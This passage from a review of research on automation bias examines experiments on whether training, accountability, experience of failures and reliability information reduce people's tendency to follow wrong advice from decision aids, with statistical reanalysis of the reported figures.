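The printed 12.80 is close to the top half of this fraction, so someone may have copied that number into the report in place of the ratio. An *F* of 3.8 is still statistically significant. If the instructions made no difference, a value this large would turn up about 3% of the time. But it is much less impressive than 12.80, and it changes the comparisons between individual groups:

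| Comparison | Difference in error rate | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson and order, against "could verify" | 21 points lower | 6 to 36 points lower |
| Lesson and order, against the order alone | 12 points lower | 27 points lower to 3 points higher |
| Order alone, against "could verify" | 9 points lower | 24 points lower to 6 points higher |

Only the first difference is clear; the second, which isolates the lesson, could be due to chance. So the lesson and the order together reduced commission errors compared with just permitting people to check, but the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from the lesson. The best estimate is that the order alone cut the error rate by nine points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than twice that.

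Accounts of this experiment disagree about which errors the lesson reduced. In a 1998 conference abstract, the researchers wrote that it reduced omission errors. The journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports a reduction in "commission, but not omission, errors", as does the NASA report. According to the NASA report, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), and neither the instructions nor anything else that Skitka varied significantly affected that number. The conference abstract is probably mistaken, since the two fuller accounts agree.

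In a 2010 review of research on automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They are right that instruction does not eliminate the bias, since the students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong directives, but it can still reduce it.

The experiment with professional crews gives more support to the pessimistic reading, because neither the lesson nor the prompts had a detectable effect on the pilots. Perhaps pilots have firmer habits than students and a short lesson can't shift them, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect of this size. Even with 32 crews in each group, an experiment would miss a true reduction of 21 points about one time in five, and a smaller experiment would miss it more often.

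The students' result may also overstate how well the lesson works. They learned about two specific errors and, minutes later, performed a task in which the experimenters counted those errors. Some of them probably guessed what the experiment was about. An employee might take a course on automation bias in January and not meet a wrong recommendation until June, and the experiment did not test whether the lesson lasts.

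### The prompt and the second person

The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on commission errors. This isn't very surprising, because the word appeared with every directive, right or wrong, and the students already knew they could check all of them. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because with 48 crews on each side of the comparison, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true reduction of ten percentage points.

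More surprisingly, adding a second person did not help. Skitka found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to follow wrong directives and equally likely to miss events that the aid did not announce. Two people have twice as many chances to notice that a gauge contradicts the aid. Suppose that the members of a pair checked independently, each as often as someone working alone, and that the pair followed a wrong directive only if both missed the contradiction. If people working alone followed 65% of wrong directives, pairs would then follow 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large.

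Skitka had set out two opposing predictions from social psychology. In many experiments, people work harder at a task when someone else is present, particularly if the task is familiar. Other experiments show social loafing, in which people do less when they share the work. She cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If each student in a pair relied partly on the other to watch the gauges, the loss of effort could have cancelled out the benefit of having a second person watch.

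A simpler explanation is that the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic. A student multiplying two-digit numbers is not watching the gauges, and even if she looks up in time, she has to tell the pilot before he presses the button. The result therefore applies to a busy colleague who shares responsibility for monitoring, and is much weaker evidence about a dedicated checker whose only job is to compare the aid's directives with the instruments.

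### The accountability experiment

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported the second experiment, which tested whether people follow fewer wrong directives when they expect to have to explain their performance to someone. Psychologists usually define accountability as this expectation, which differs from responsibility, the duty to do the task.

There were good reasons to expect an effect. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgments thought in more complex ways and gave less weight to the information they received first. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews this work. The finding about first information is particularly relevant to decision aids, because an aid's message is often the first thing an operator learns about a problem.

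The 181 participants were again students working on a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those not held accountable for anything. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a later paper about an experiment on hiring software, reports that the first group also checked the aid more often. Students held accountable for their tracking or response speed showed no such benefit.

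The kind of accountability matters because people seem to put their effort into whatever they will have to answer for. A hospital that reviews how quickly its staff clear alerts, for example, should not expect the review to make staff better at catching wrong alerts.

The same pattern raises doubt about whether accountability caused the improvement. An experimenter who tells a student that she will have to account for her accuracy also tells her that accuracy is the goal, and that goal alone might have made her try harder. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need another group that had the same goal but did not expect to have to explain its performance.

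The crew experiment provides a rough substitute for that group. Skitka told all of those students that their job was to respond correctly and accurately, and those she merely allowed to verify still followed 64% of the wrong directives. So stating the goal does not seem to be enough. But this compares two experiments, and a sentence in a general briefing probably makes less of an impression than learning that the experimenter will ask only about accuracy.

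The student experiment in the 1996 conference abstract by Mosier and colleagues may well be this same experiment, reported early. The abstract attributes the improvement to students who *felt* accountable and doesn't mention which group they had been in. If it is the same experiment, the findings about the students' feelings and the effect of the instructions come from two analyses of one set of data, and we shouldn't count them as separate confirmations.

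Wilkins also raises the concern that in earlier studies the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed in the room. People tend to comply with an authority who is present, so the effect might weaken when the operator is alone and the review is weeks away. He tried to test this with 40 people who played a computer simulation alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed no one was collecting data.

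The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the resources players shared, their own scores and their partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the measure of accountability itself. The simulation did not measure how often people followed wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about commission errors. Believing that nobody is recording their results could also lower players' effort, so the differences might not come from the interview.

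### Later tests

Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability with automation. One was the 2000 experiment. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates searched for targets in a simulated combat task. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

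We would expect more errors with the worse aid even if people checked both aids equally carefully. An aid that is 60% reliable gives 40 wrong answers in 100, and one that is 80% reliable gives 20. Students who followed half of the wrong answers would make 20 errors with the first aid and 10 with the second. If following wrong advice was the main source of errors, accountable students with the worse aid must have rejected a larger share of the wrong advice than those with the better aid. That is encouraging, but with four groups of about 13 students each, the difference in errors between the aids could easily have seemed to disappear by chance.

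Kupfer and colleagues got a less favourable result. Their 93 participants chose candidates for two jobs using a dashboard that scored each applicant. About 90% were full-time students, and ten had some experience in human resources. One group received only basic information about the dashboard. A second group also learned how the software calculated its scores and that similar systems had made errors. They also read that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

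The group warned about errors checked more than the group given basic information. The group given the responsibility instruction did not, even though the researchers had expected it to. Both the warned group and the responsibility group were told to verify, so an order alone can't explain why only one of them checked more. Perhaps being told specifically that such systems make errors gave people a reason to check, while a paragraph about their legal duties did not. But the two texts differed in several ways, including the explanation of how the software worked.

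Participants who checked more tended to choose better candidates, but this was only a correlation. The warning raised people's opinion of their own decisions, but that doesn't show that the decisions improved.

Making students accountable for their overall performance or accuracy lowered automation bias, but when Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots accountable, the instructions had no significant effect. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still presented this kind of accountability as having lowered the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that the size of the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

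Accountability can also lead professionals to make more errors. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. On three occasions the radiologists also saw what they took to be an AI system's results, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The radiologists made more errors on these 12 when they believed that the AI's results would stay on file than when they believed that the results would be deleted.

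Six radiologists are too few to establish how large this effect is, but legal risk could plausibly explain it. If a doctor overrules the software and is wrong, a lawyer could use the record against her, whereas agreeing with the software gives her something to cite in her defence. The students in the 2000 experiment had no such protection, because an experimenter who knew the right answers would not accept "the aid told me to" as an excuse. Whether accountability makes people check more may therefore depend on whether the person they answer to would accept that excuse.

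## Being told about failures compared with experiencing them

Except for adding a second crew member, all the remedies Skitka and her colleagues tried involved telling people something. Another option is to let operators see the aid fail. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people who have experienced wrong advice are harder to mislead than people who have only been told it can happen.

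### The life-support task

Participants supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. Five subsystems regulate conditions such as oxygen, cabin pressure and temperature, and normally run automatically. Occasionally a part fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open, and a red alarm comes on. Participants then have to work out the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about once or twice a minute. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the alarm stays red if it was the wrong one, so participants find out about their mistakes, which Skitka's students may not have done.

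The aid gives a diagnosis with each alarm, which the operator can check against the system's readings. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on the relevant tank, flow meter or graph, and then stays visible for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. Most faults required two to four, and the most complex ones also required two adjustments to the system to see how it responded. Because the computer logs every click, the researchers could calculate what share of the necessary checks each person had made before ordering the repair. Skitka had no record of whether her students looked at the gauges.

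The participants were engineering students who had never used the simulator but received about four hours of training, mostly in finding faults without the aid. The experimenters told them all that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses before accepting them. None of these experiments included an unwarned group, so they can only show what experience adds to a warning. Each rate below is based on one wrong diagnosis per person.

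### Meeting a wrong diagnosis

In the group's first experiment on failure training, published in 2008, half of the 24 participants were only warned that the aid could fail, while the other half also encountered wrong diagnoses during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey from the same year, summarises what appears to be an earlier report of this experiment, in which the students who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly.

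It is much less certain whether they also made fewer errors. Only five participants (21%) followed the wrong diagnosis in the test. With two groups of 12, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the same group. Even if four of the five had been in the group that was only warned, chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that experience increases checking, but it was too small to show whether experience prevents errors.

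A later experiment with 88 students was better suited to that question. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues describes it in more detail, so the two count as one result. Only half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong one that the researchers used to measure errors.

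| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one failure of the aid cut the error rate by about 16 percentage points. The difference is barely statistically significant, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 29 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large.

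Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, there were six errors after 5 correct diagnoses and three after 20, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had expected errors to become more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses, because people who check repeatedly and find nothing wrong might stop checking. A session of about two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, and an operator who has seen a thousand correct diagnoses over two years might behave quite differently.

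The early failure also sharply lowered the students' trust ratings for the aid, but these slowly recovered as correct diagnoses accumulated. The students' checking did not decline as their trust recovered. In the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for the others. The trust ratings were therefore a poor guide to how carefully the students checked the aid.

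Seeing an early failure also gave these students information about how often the aid failed. They had been warned only that it was imperfect. A student who saw the aid get its first diagnosis wrong had reason to expect more failures than one who had seen only correct diagnoses. The first student may have checked more because she had experienced a failure or because she estimated a higher failure rate. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a third group that was told a specific failure rate but never saw a failure.

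### Missed alarms teach people about missed alarms

The companion study by Bahner and colleagues shows that experiencing one kind of failure does not protect people from another. Half of the students again received only the warning. For the other half, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training, but its diagnoses were always correct. After each practice unit, the experimenter told these students how well they had detected the faults.

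In the test, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the rates for the same two groups were 22% and 18%. The warned students evidently learned from their first real failure what the others had learned in training.

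The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the participants (17 of 23, after the researchers excluded one of the 24 recruits) followed its diagnosis, divided almost equally between the two groups. Later accounts, including one by Manzey, give 75%. Before this fault, the aid had already missed two others in every participant's test. Most of the warned group had probably noticed at least one of these misses, or their omission errors would not have fallen so steeply. Most of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis, despite knowing from experience that the aid could fail.

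The reverse also seems to hold. In the 2008 experiment, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues see some benefit in this, because people can distrust one function of a machine without rejecting the whole machine. But trainers would have to include an example of every important kind of failure, and they may not know all of them in advance.

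Another research team tested failure training with a longer delay. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task with an aid that was fully reliable, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which fits the Berlin result. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. Trust differed between the three groups after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

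### How much the first-failure rate varies

Manzey's group ran two other experiments that measured how people respond to a first wrong diagnosis. In one, 42 students used one of three versions of an aid, and 14 worked without one. The simplest version only gave a diagnosis. The second also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out those steps once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

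Eighteen of the 42 students who received the wrong advice (43%) followed it. Only one of the 14 unaided students (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault, so it was not especially hard to identify. The wrong advice made an error about six times as likely.

The version of the aid made no significant difference. The rates were 43% for the simplest version, 50% for the one that listed steps and 36% for the one that carried them out. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study of pilots that did find a difference between types of aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Inaccurate aids made the pilots perform worse than they did with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

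In the other experiment, 32 students used the aid in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The wrong diagnosis came near the end of the second session, when half the students were rested and half were sleep-deprived. Seven of the 16 rested students followed it, but only one of the 16 sleep-deprived students did.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
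|---|---|
| First failure-training experiment (half had met wrong diagnoses) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, three versions of the aid | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Sleep experiment, rested | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Sleep experiment, after more than 20 hours awake | 1 of 16 (6%) |

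Even among rested students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, the rate of following wrong advice ranged from 20% to 74% across experiments. The students were similar, used versions of the same simulation and received much the same warning. The experiments differed in how long people practised, which version of the aid they used and what had happened earlier in the session, and none isolated the cause of the variation. The students with the 20% rate had to pass a 45-minute test of their own fault-finding to take part, which may have lowered their rate. Any one of these figures is a poor guide to how often warned people follow wrong advice in general.

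### Opening the readings without taking them in

The click records show that some of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis ordered the repair before opening all the readings they needed, while others had opened all of them.

Many of the people who followed the wrong advice had checked it first. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, 11 of the 18 students who made this error had made every necessary check. The proportion was 5 of 11 in the 88-student experiment and about one in five in the companion study. Across these experiments, a little over 40% of the 46 errors came from people who, according to the computer's records, had done what the warning asked.

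The timing of their clicks suggests that these students didn't notice the contradiction, rather than seeing it and deciding to trust the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues divided the time each student spent checking by the number of readings opened. While the aid was right, students who later made the error spent about as long on each reading as those who avoided it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down considerably, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. We would expect at least some hesitation if they had noticed the conflict and weighed it.

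The researchers call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it with experiments in which people fail to notice something right in front of them. They think a simple misunderstanding is unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. The low error rate among unaided students supports this view.

However, the timing comparison covers all 18 students who made the error, not just the 11 who completed every check. A click also proves only that a reading was on the screen. Some students may have opened readings out of habit without really looking at them, in which case "clicking but not looking" would be a better name.

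In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings, compared with 4 of the 5 who had checked completely but still accepted it. Three students said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was actually much lower.

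This closely resembles the airline pilots' phantom memory of fire signs that the simulator had never shown, and it is ambiguous in the same way. The students answered after accepting the diagnosis, so they may have misread the flow at the time, or they may have forgotten it and inferred it from the diagnosis. In either case, they were not knowingly overruling the evidence.

Operators can therefore obey an order to verify an aid's advice and still follow that advice when it is wrong. An employer who logged whether staff had opened the relevant records before accepting the advice would have found nothing wrong with the work of those 11 students. Under a stricter procedure, operators might have to write down what a reading shows before they see the diagnosis, or at least before they can accept it. The Berlin experiments did not test this procedure, but it targets the step where these students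 failed.

### Why people don't check properly

Psychologists have offered three main explanations. People may want to save effort, they may regard the aid as an authority whose analysis is better than their own, or they may feel they share responsibility with it and can leave part of the job undone.

Saving effort seems to be the best explanation for the incomplete checks. Students made 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, 93% when they needed three or four, and 91% when they also had to adjust the system. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened nearly all of the essential ones. This seems a sensible way to save effort, though whether it would be rational to check even less depends on how often the aid fails and how serious an error would be.

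*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, adds that people tend to monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The students in the life-support experiments always had two other tasks, so the experiments can't show how well they would have checked with nothing else to do.

In the sleep experiment, the sleepy students opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% when rested, and spent about three seconds longer on each diagnosis. This is hard to explain if people skip checks simply because checking is tiring, since exhausted people should then skip more. The sleepy students also reported greater effort and responded more slowly to the icon, so they seem to have shifted attention from a less important task to checking. Perhaps they knew that they were likely to make mistakes and compensated. Eight errors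 among 32 people are too few to rely on heavily, and they don't show that tired operators are safer. But the result suggests that people adjust their effort to the risk they perceive, rather than simply making as little effort as possible.

The aid's authority explains less than one might expect. Someone who defers to an authority should notice the conflict and side with the aid, but only one of the 11 students in the memory test did so. Skitka's students did not favour the computer either when they read about such conflicts on paper. Trust also recovered without any decline in checking, which suggests that how people rate the aid is not closely linked to how they treat it. Authority could still have an effect earlier, by making people so sure of what a reading will show that they hardly look at it. That could explain why three students remembered a normal nitrogen flow, but so could inattention.

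There is even less evidence on shared responsibility. Every student worked alone with the aid, and the researchers never varied who was responsible for mistakes. The closest test is the comparison between versions of the aid, because students whose aid also carried out the repair had handed over more of the job. These students accepted diagnoses in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two groups. On the most complex faults, they were also more likely to skip the adjustments needed to verify the diagnosis. However, they did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often. Saving effort could explain the skipped adjustments just as well as shared responsibility, because these students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair and may have fallen out of the habit.

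## Experiments that varied what people were told about reliability

The students Manzey tested all heard the same warning, as did everyone who used the aid in Skitka's experiments, so those results cannot show how many errors the warning prevented. A few other experiments randomly assigned people to receive different statements about the aid, but most compared two statements rather than a warning with no statement.

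### Pilots in simulated icing

Ice on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can cause a stall. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the stall can make it worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays meant to help pilots respond to icing. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. One group had no aid, one had a status display that gave the location of the ice, and one had a command display that recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time.

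Sarter also co-wrote a report on the wider research project, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, which gives the stall rates:

| | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% |
| Correct advice | 18.08% |
| Wrong advice | 88.89% |

Correct advice lowered the stall rate by about 12 percentage points, and wrong advice raised it by 59. If 70% of the advice is correct, these rates imply a stall on about 39% of approaches (0.70 × 18.08 + 0.30 × 88.89), so the pilots would have stalled less often without the aid. The advice would have had to be correct about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without the aid. These estimates assume that wrong advice didn't happen to fall on the harder approaches.

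The 88.89% may also come from only a few cases. It equals eight-ninths, which could mean 16 stalls in 18 approaches or 64 in 72, and Bragg and colleagues do not report the counts or give separate figures for the two displays.

The stall rate differs from the commission error rate because some pilots would have stalled without any advice, and others may have followed wrong advice but recovered in time. Checking was much harder than in Skitka's flight task, where students only had to glance at a gauge. The simulator reproduced physical signs of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or the controls, but pilots had to interpret them quickly. In a survey that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, and pilots cannot always see the tailplane. The high stall rate is therefore better evidence of how much damage wrong advice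 can do than of carelessness.

Wrong advice did more harm with the command display, as Manzey and colleagues noted, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore thought that status displays might be safer in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot with a status display still has to choose a response, which gives her another chance to notice that something is wrong. Bragg and colleagues, however, thought commands might be preferable when a pilot has to respond immediately, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action.

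Neither account mentions what the pilots were told about the aid's reliability. The researchers saw excessive trust as a problem, and a second experiment tested whether better information would help.

### One overall figure or a new figure each time

The second experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own advice. According to *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation on such displays, the overall reliability was 70%, and the updated display covered the current approach and the previous four.

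Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, pilots who knew only the aid's overall accuracy made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially under high workload.

Knowing an aid's overall reliability does little to help a pilot decide whether to follow a particular diagnosis. Suppose an aid diagnoses 100 cases of icing as wing or tailplane and is right in 70, while a pilot judging unaided would be right in 60. If she knows only the 70% figure, her best policy is to follow every diagnosis, including the 30 wrong ones, so her commission error rate is 100%. Being more careful would not improve her results unless she had some way to check the diagnoses.

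Now suppose the aid signals that it is 90% likely to be right in half of the cases and 50% likely in the other half. The pilot can follow it in the first half and use her own judgment in the second:

| | Overall figure only | Confidence for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 30 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Correct diagnoses rejected | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 |
| Total errors | 30 | 25 |

In this invented example, case-specific confidence halves the commission error rate without any improvement in the aid or the pilot. But she now rejects ten correct diagnoses, so total errors fall by only a sixth.

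An overall reliability figure can also reassure people. According to Price's review of earlier research, stated reliability begins to increase trust and reliance at about 70%, whereas people tend to distrust an aid they believe is less than 60% reliable. The pilots in the first group may have taken "70%" as more of a recommendation than a warning.

In the 2006 experiment, McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots with the updated display more often reversed their first response to the icing when it was not working. Part of the display's benefit may therefore have come after pilots had already followed wrong advice. A pilot who reverses in time avoids a stall but has still made a commission error. Avoiding the stall matters more to an airline, but the display would help less in tasks where the first action cannot be undone.

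All 30 pilots also missed an equipment failure that they were supposed to spot on a separate panel. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a good sign because the confidence display had apparently not added to the pilots' burden. Price correctly objects that the test cannot detect a difference between the groups if everyone in both misses the failure. The result therefore leaves open whether a confidence display draws attention away from other instruments.

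Every pilot in this experiment knew something about the aid's reliability, so the experiment compared two ways of informing people but did not measure the effect of informing them at all. Price tried to fill part of that gap with a control group that saw no confidence display. Her participants chose prescription drug insurance plans using software that recommended one. She tested several displays, including cartoon-like faces whose expressions conveyed the software's confidence. None of them changed people's trust or improved their decisions compared with no display.

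Price suggests that the type of task may explain the difference from the pilots. Comparing insurance plans takes a lot of attention, and people with no attention to spare can make little use of extra information. But the pilots were busy too, and the updated display helped them. Another possible explanation is that the software showed people how each recommendation had turned out after every choice, which may have been enough for them to judge it. An experiment with 15 pilots per group is weak evidence that confidence displays work in general, and researchers have since tried a similar signal with doctors.

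Measuring whether reliability information helps people is difficult. Some systems for preventing friendly fire use a device on the rifle to query a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. Researchers have used response bias, a person's general leaning towards one answer, to measure how much people rely on such a system after learning how reliable it is. But a soldier whose system outperforms her own eyesight is right to rely on it more than she ignores it. Learning its true reliability could therefore improve her decisions overall while also leading her to follow more of its mistakes.

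### Cadets and an adviser "still undergoing testing"

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) kept the advice the same and changed only the description of its source. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed five easier and five harder trials, with seven or ten seconds to look. They gave a first answer, saw the advice, and confirmed or changed their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. In some trials participants were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and in others that it was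 "still undergoing testing and being trained". On average, one trial in nine had no advice.

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, a statistically significant difference. Among younger members of the public, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the full survey, however, people changed their answers more often for the extensively tested adviser.

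These percentages include correct advice and advice from human analysts, so they are not commission error rates. They may also be too low, because Kahn and colleagues give overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in their text, but 14% and 23% in their tables of descriptive statistics. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures.

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the adviser is. The response was sensible given the description, but the experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct, so about half of it was wrong whatever the description. With only two possible answers, such advice is no better than tossing a coin. The reassuring description therefore led cadets to change more answers with no expected gain in accuracy. Price describes an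 earlier target-detection experiment with a similar result, in which people trusted an "expert" system more than a "novice" one although only the instructions differed.

The comparison also lacks a neutral condition, because every adviser came with either a reassuring or a cautionary description. Some of the gap between 8.5% and 4.6% may come from the reassurance rather than the caution.

### How often cadets followed wrong advice

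Kahn and colleagues report "automation bias" in 3.9% of cases for cadets and 9.0% for the public. They counted switches to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended, using only the easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check. There were two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the wrong one had started with the right one, which makes each switch a negative consultation.

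The percentages come from 20 cases out of 516 for cadets and 143 out of 1,592 for the public. According to the text, the researchers kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The totals suggest otherwise. Each participant had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved advice from an AI, so we would expect this many easier trials with AI advice:

Cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

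Public: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

Both numbers are very close to the printed totals, while there would be only about half as many trials with contradictory advice. The denominator is therefore almost certainly every easier trial with AI advice, right or wrong. Since about half of that advice was wrong, the rate per piece of wrong advice is about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, roughly double the published figures.

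A separate analysis by Kahn and colleagues supports this. It covers 870 trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

Even these rates include trials in which the person's first answer was already wrong, so there was no correct answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and members of the public 52%. If their first answers in the easier trials were about as accurate, cadets abandoned roughly 10% of their correct answers after wrong advice, and members of the public roughly 35%.

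| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Per easier trial with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Per piece of wrong AI advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Per piece of wrong AI advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The gap may also exist because members of the public were guessing. Their practice score was 52%, barely better than chance with two possible answers, even though they had no time limit and received feedback. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to an adviser's, so switching doesn't show that she failed to weigh the evidence. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which did not significantly predict errors. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have missed much of its effect.

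It is also unclear whether the cadets were better at spotting wrong advice or just less willing to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of cases for cadets and 45.1% for the public. For the public that is 718 cases, but the AI was right in only about 800. Such a high count makes sense only if it includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it doesn't show how often people turned down correct advice that they needed.

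The cadets were still in training and averaged just under 23 years old, so the results do not show how experienced officers would behave. Of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted, 236 volunteered and received a small amount of course credit. The researchers surveyed the cadets in May 2025 but the public in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and people learned a great deal about the mistakes of AI systems over the next two and a half years. Kahn and colleagues think the surveys are still comparable because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. Identifying the aircraft does not, but deciding whether to believe an algorithm may. The gap between the groups could reflect military education, the time between the surveys, or the kind of person who goes to West Point.

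The evidence that the description affected cadets is stronger, because the researchers randomised it within a single group at a single time. However, Kahn and colleagues do not report how often cadets followed wrong advice under each description. Calling an adviser untested may have prevented some commission errors, but it may equally have made cadets ignore correct and wrong advice alike.

### Warnings compared with no warning

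The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues came closer to testing this directly, but it combined the warning with an explanation of the software and an instruction to verify, so the effect of the warning alone remains unknown.

Chatbots make the question more pressing because many display the same short disclaimer with every answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people who see a disclaimer repeatedly may stop noticing it, and that others may take a sentence such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

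If people stop noticing the disclaimer, those who see it should eventually follow wrong advice about as often as those who don't. If they take it as a sign of honesty, they should follow wrong advice more often than people who don't see it. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt fits the first explanation better, but none of the experiments with pilots or cadets tested the second.

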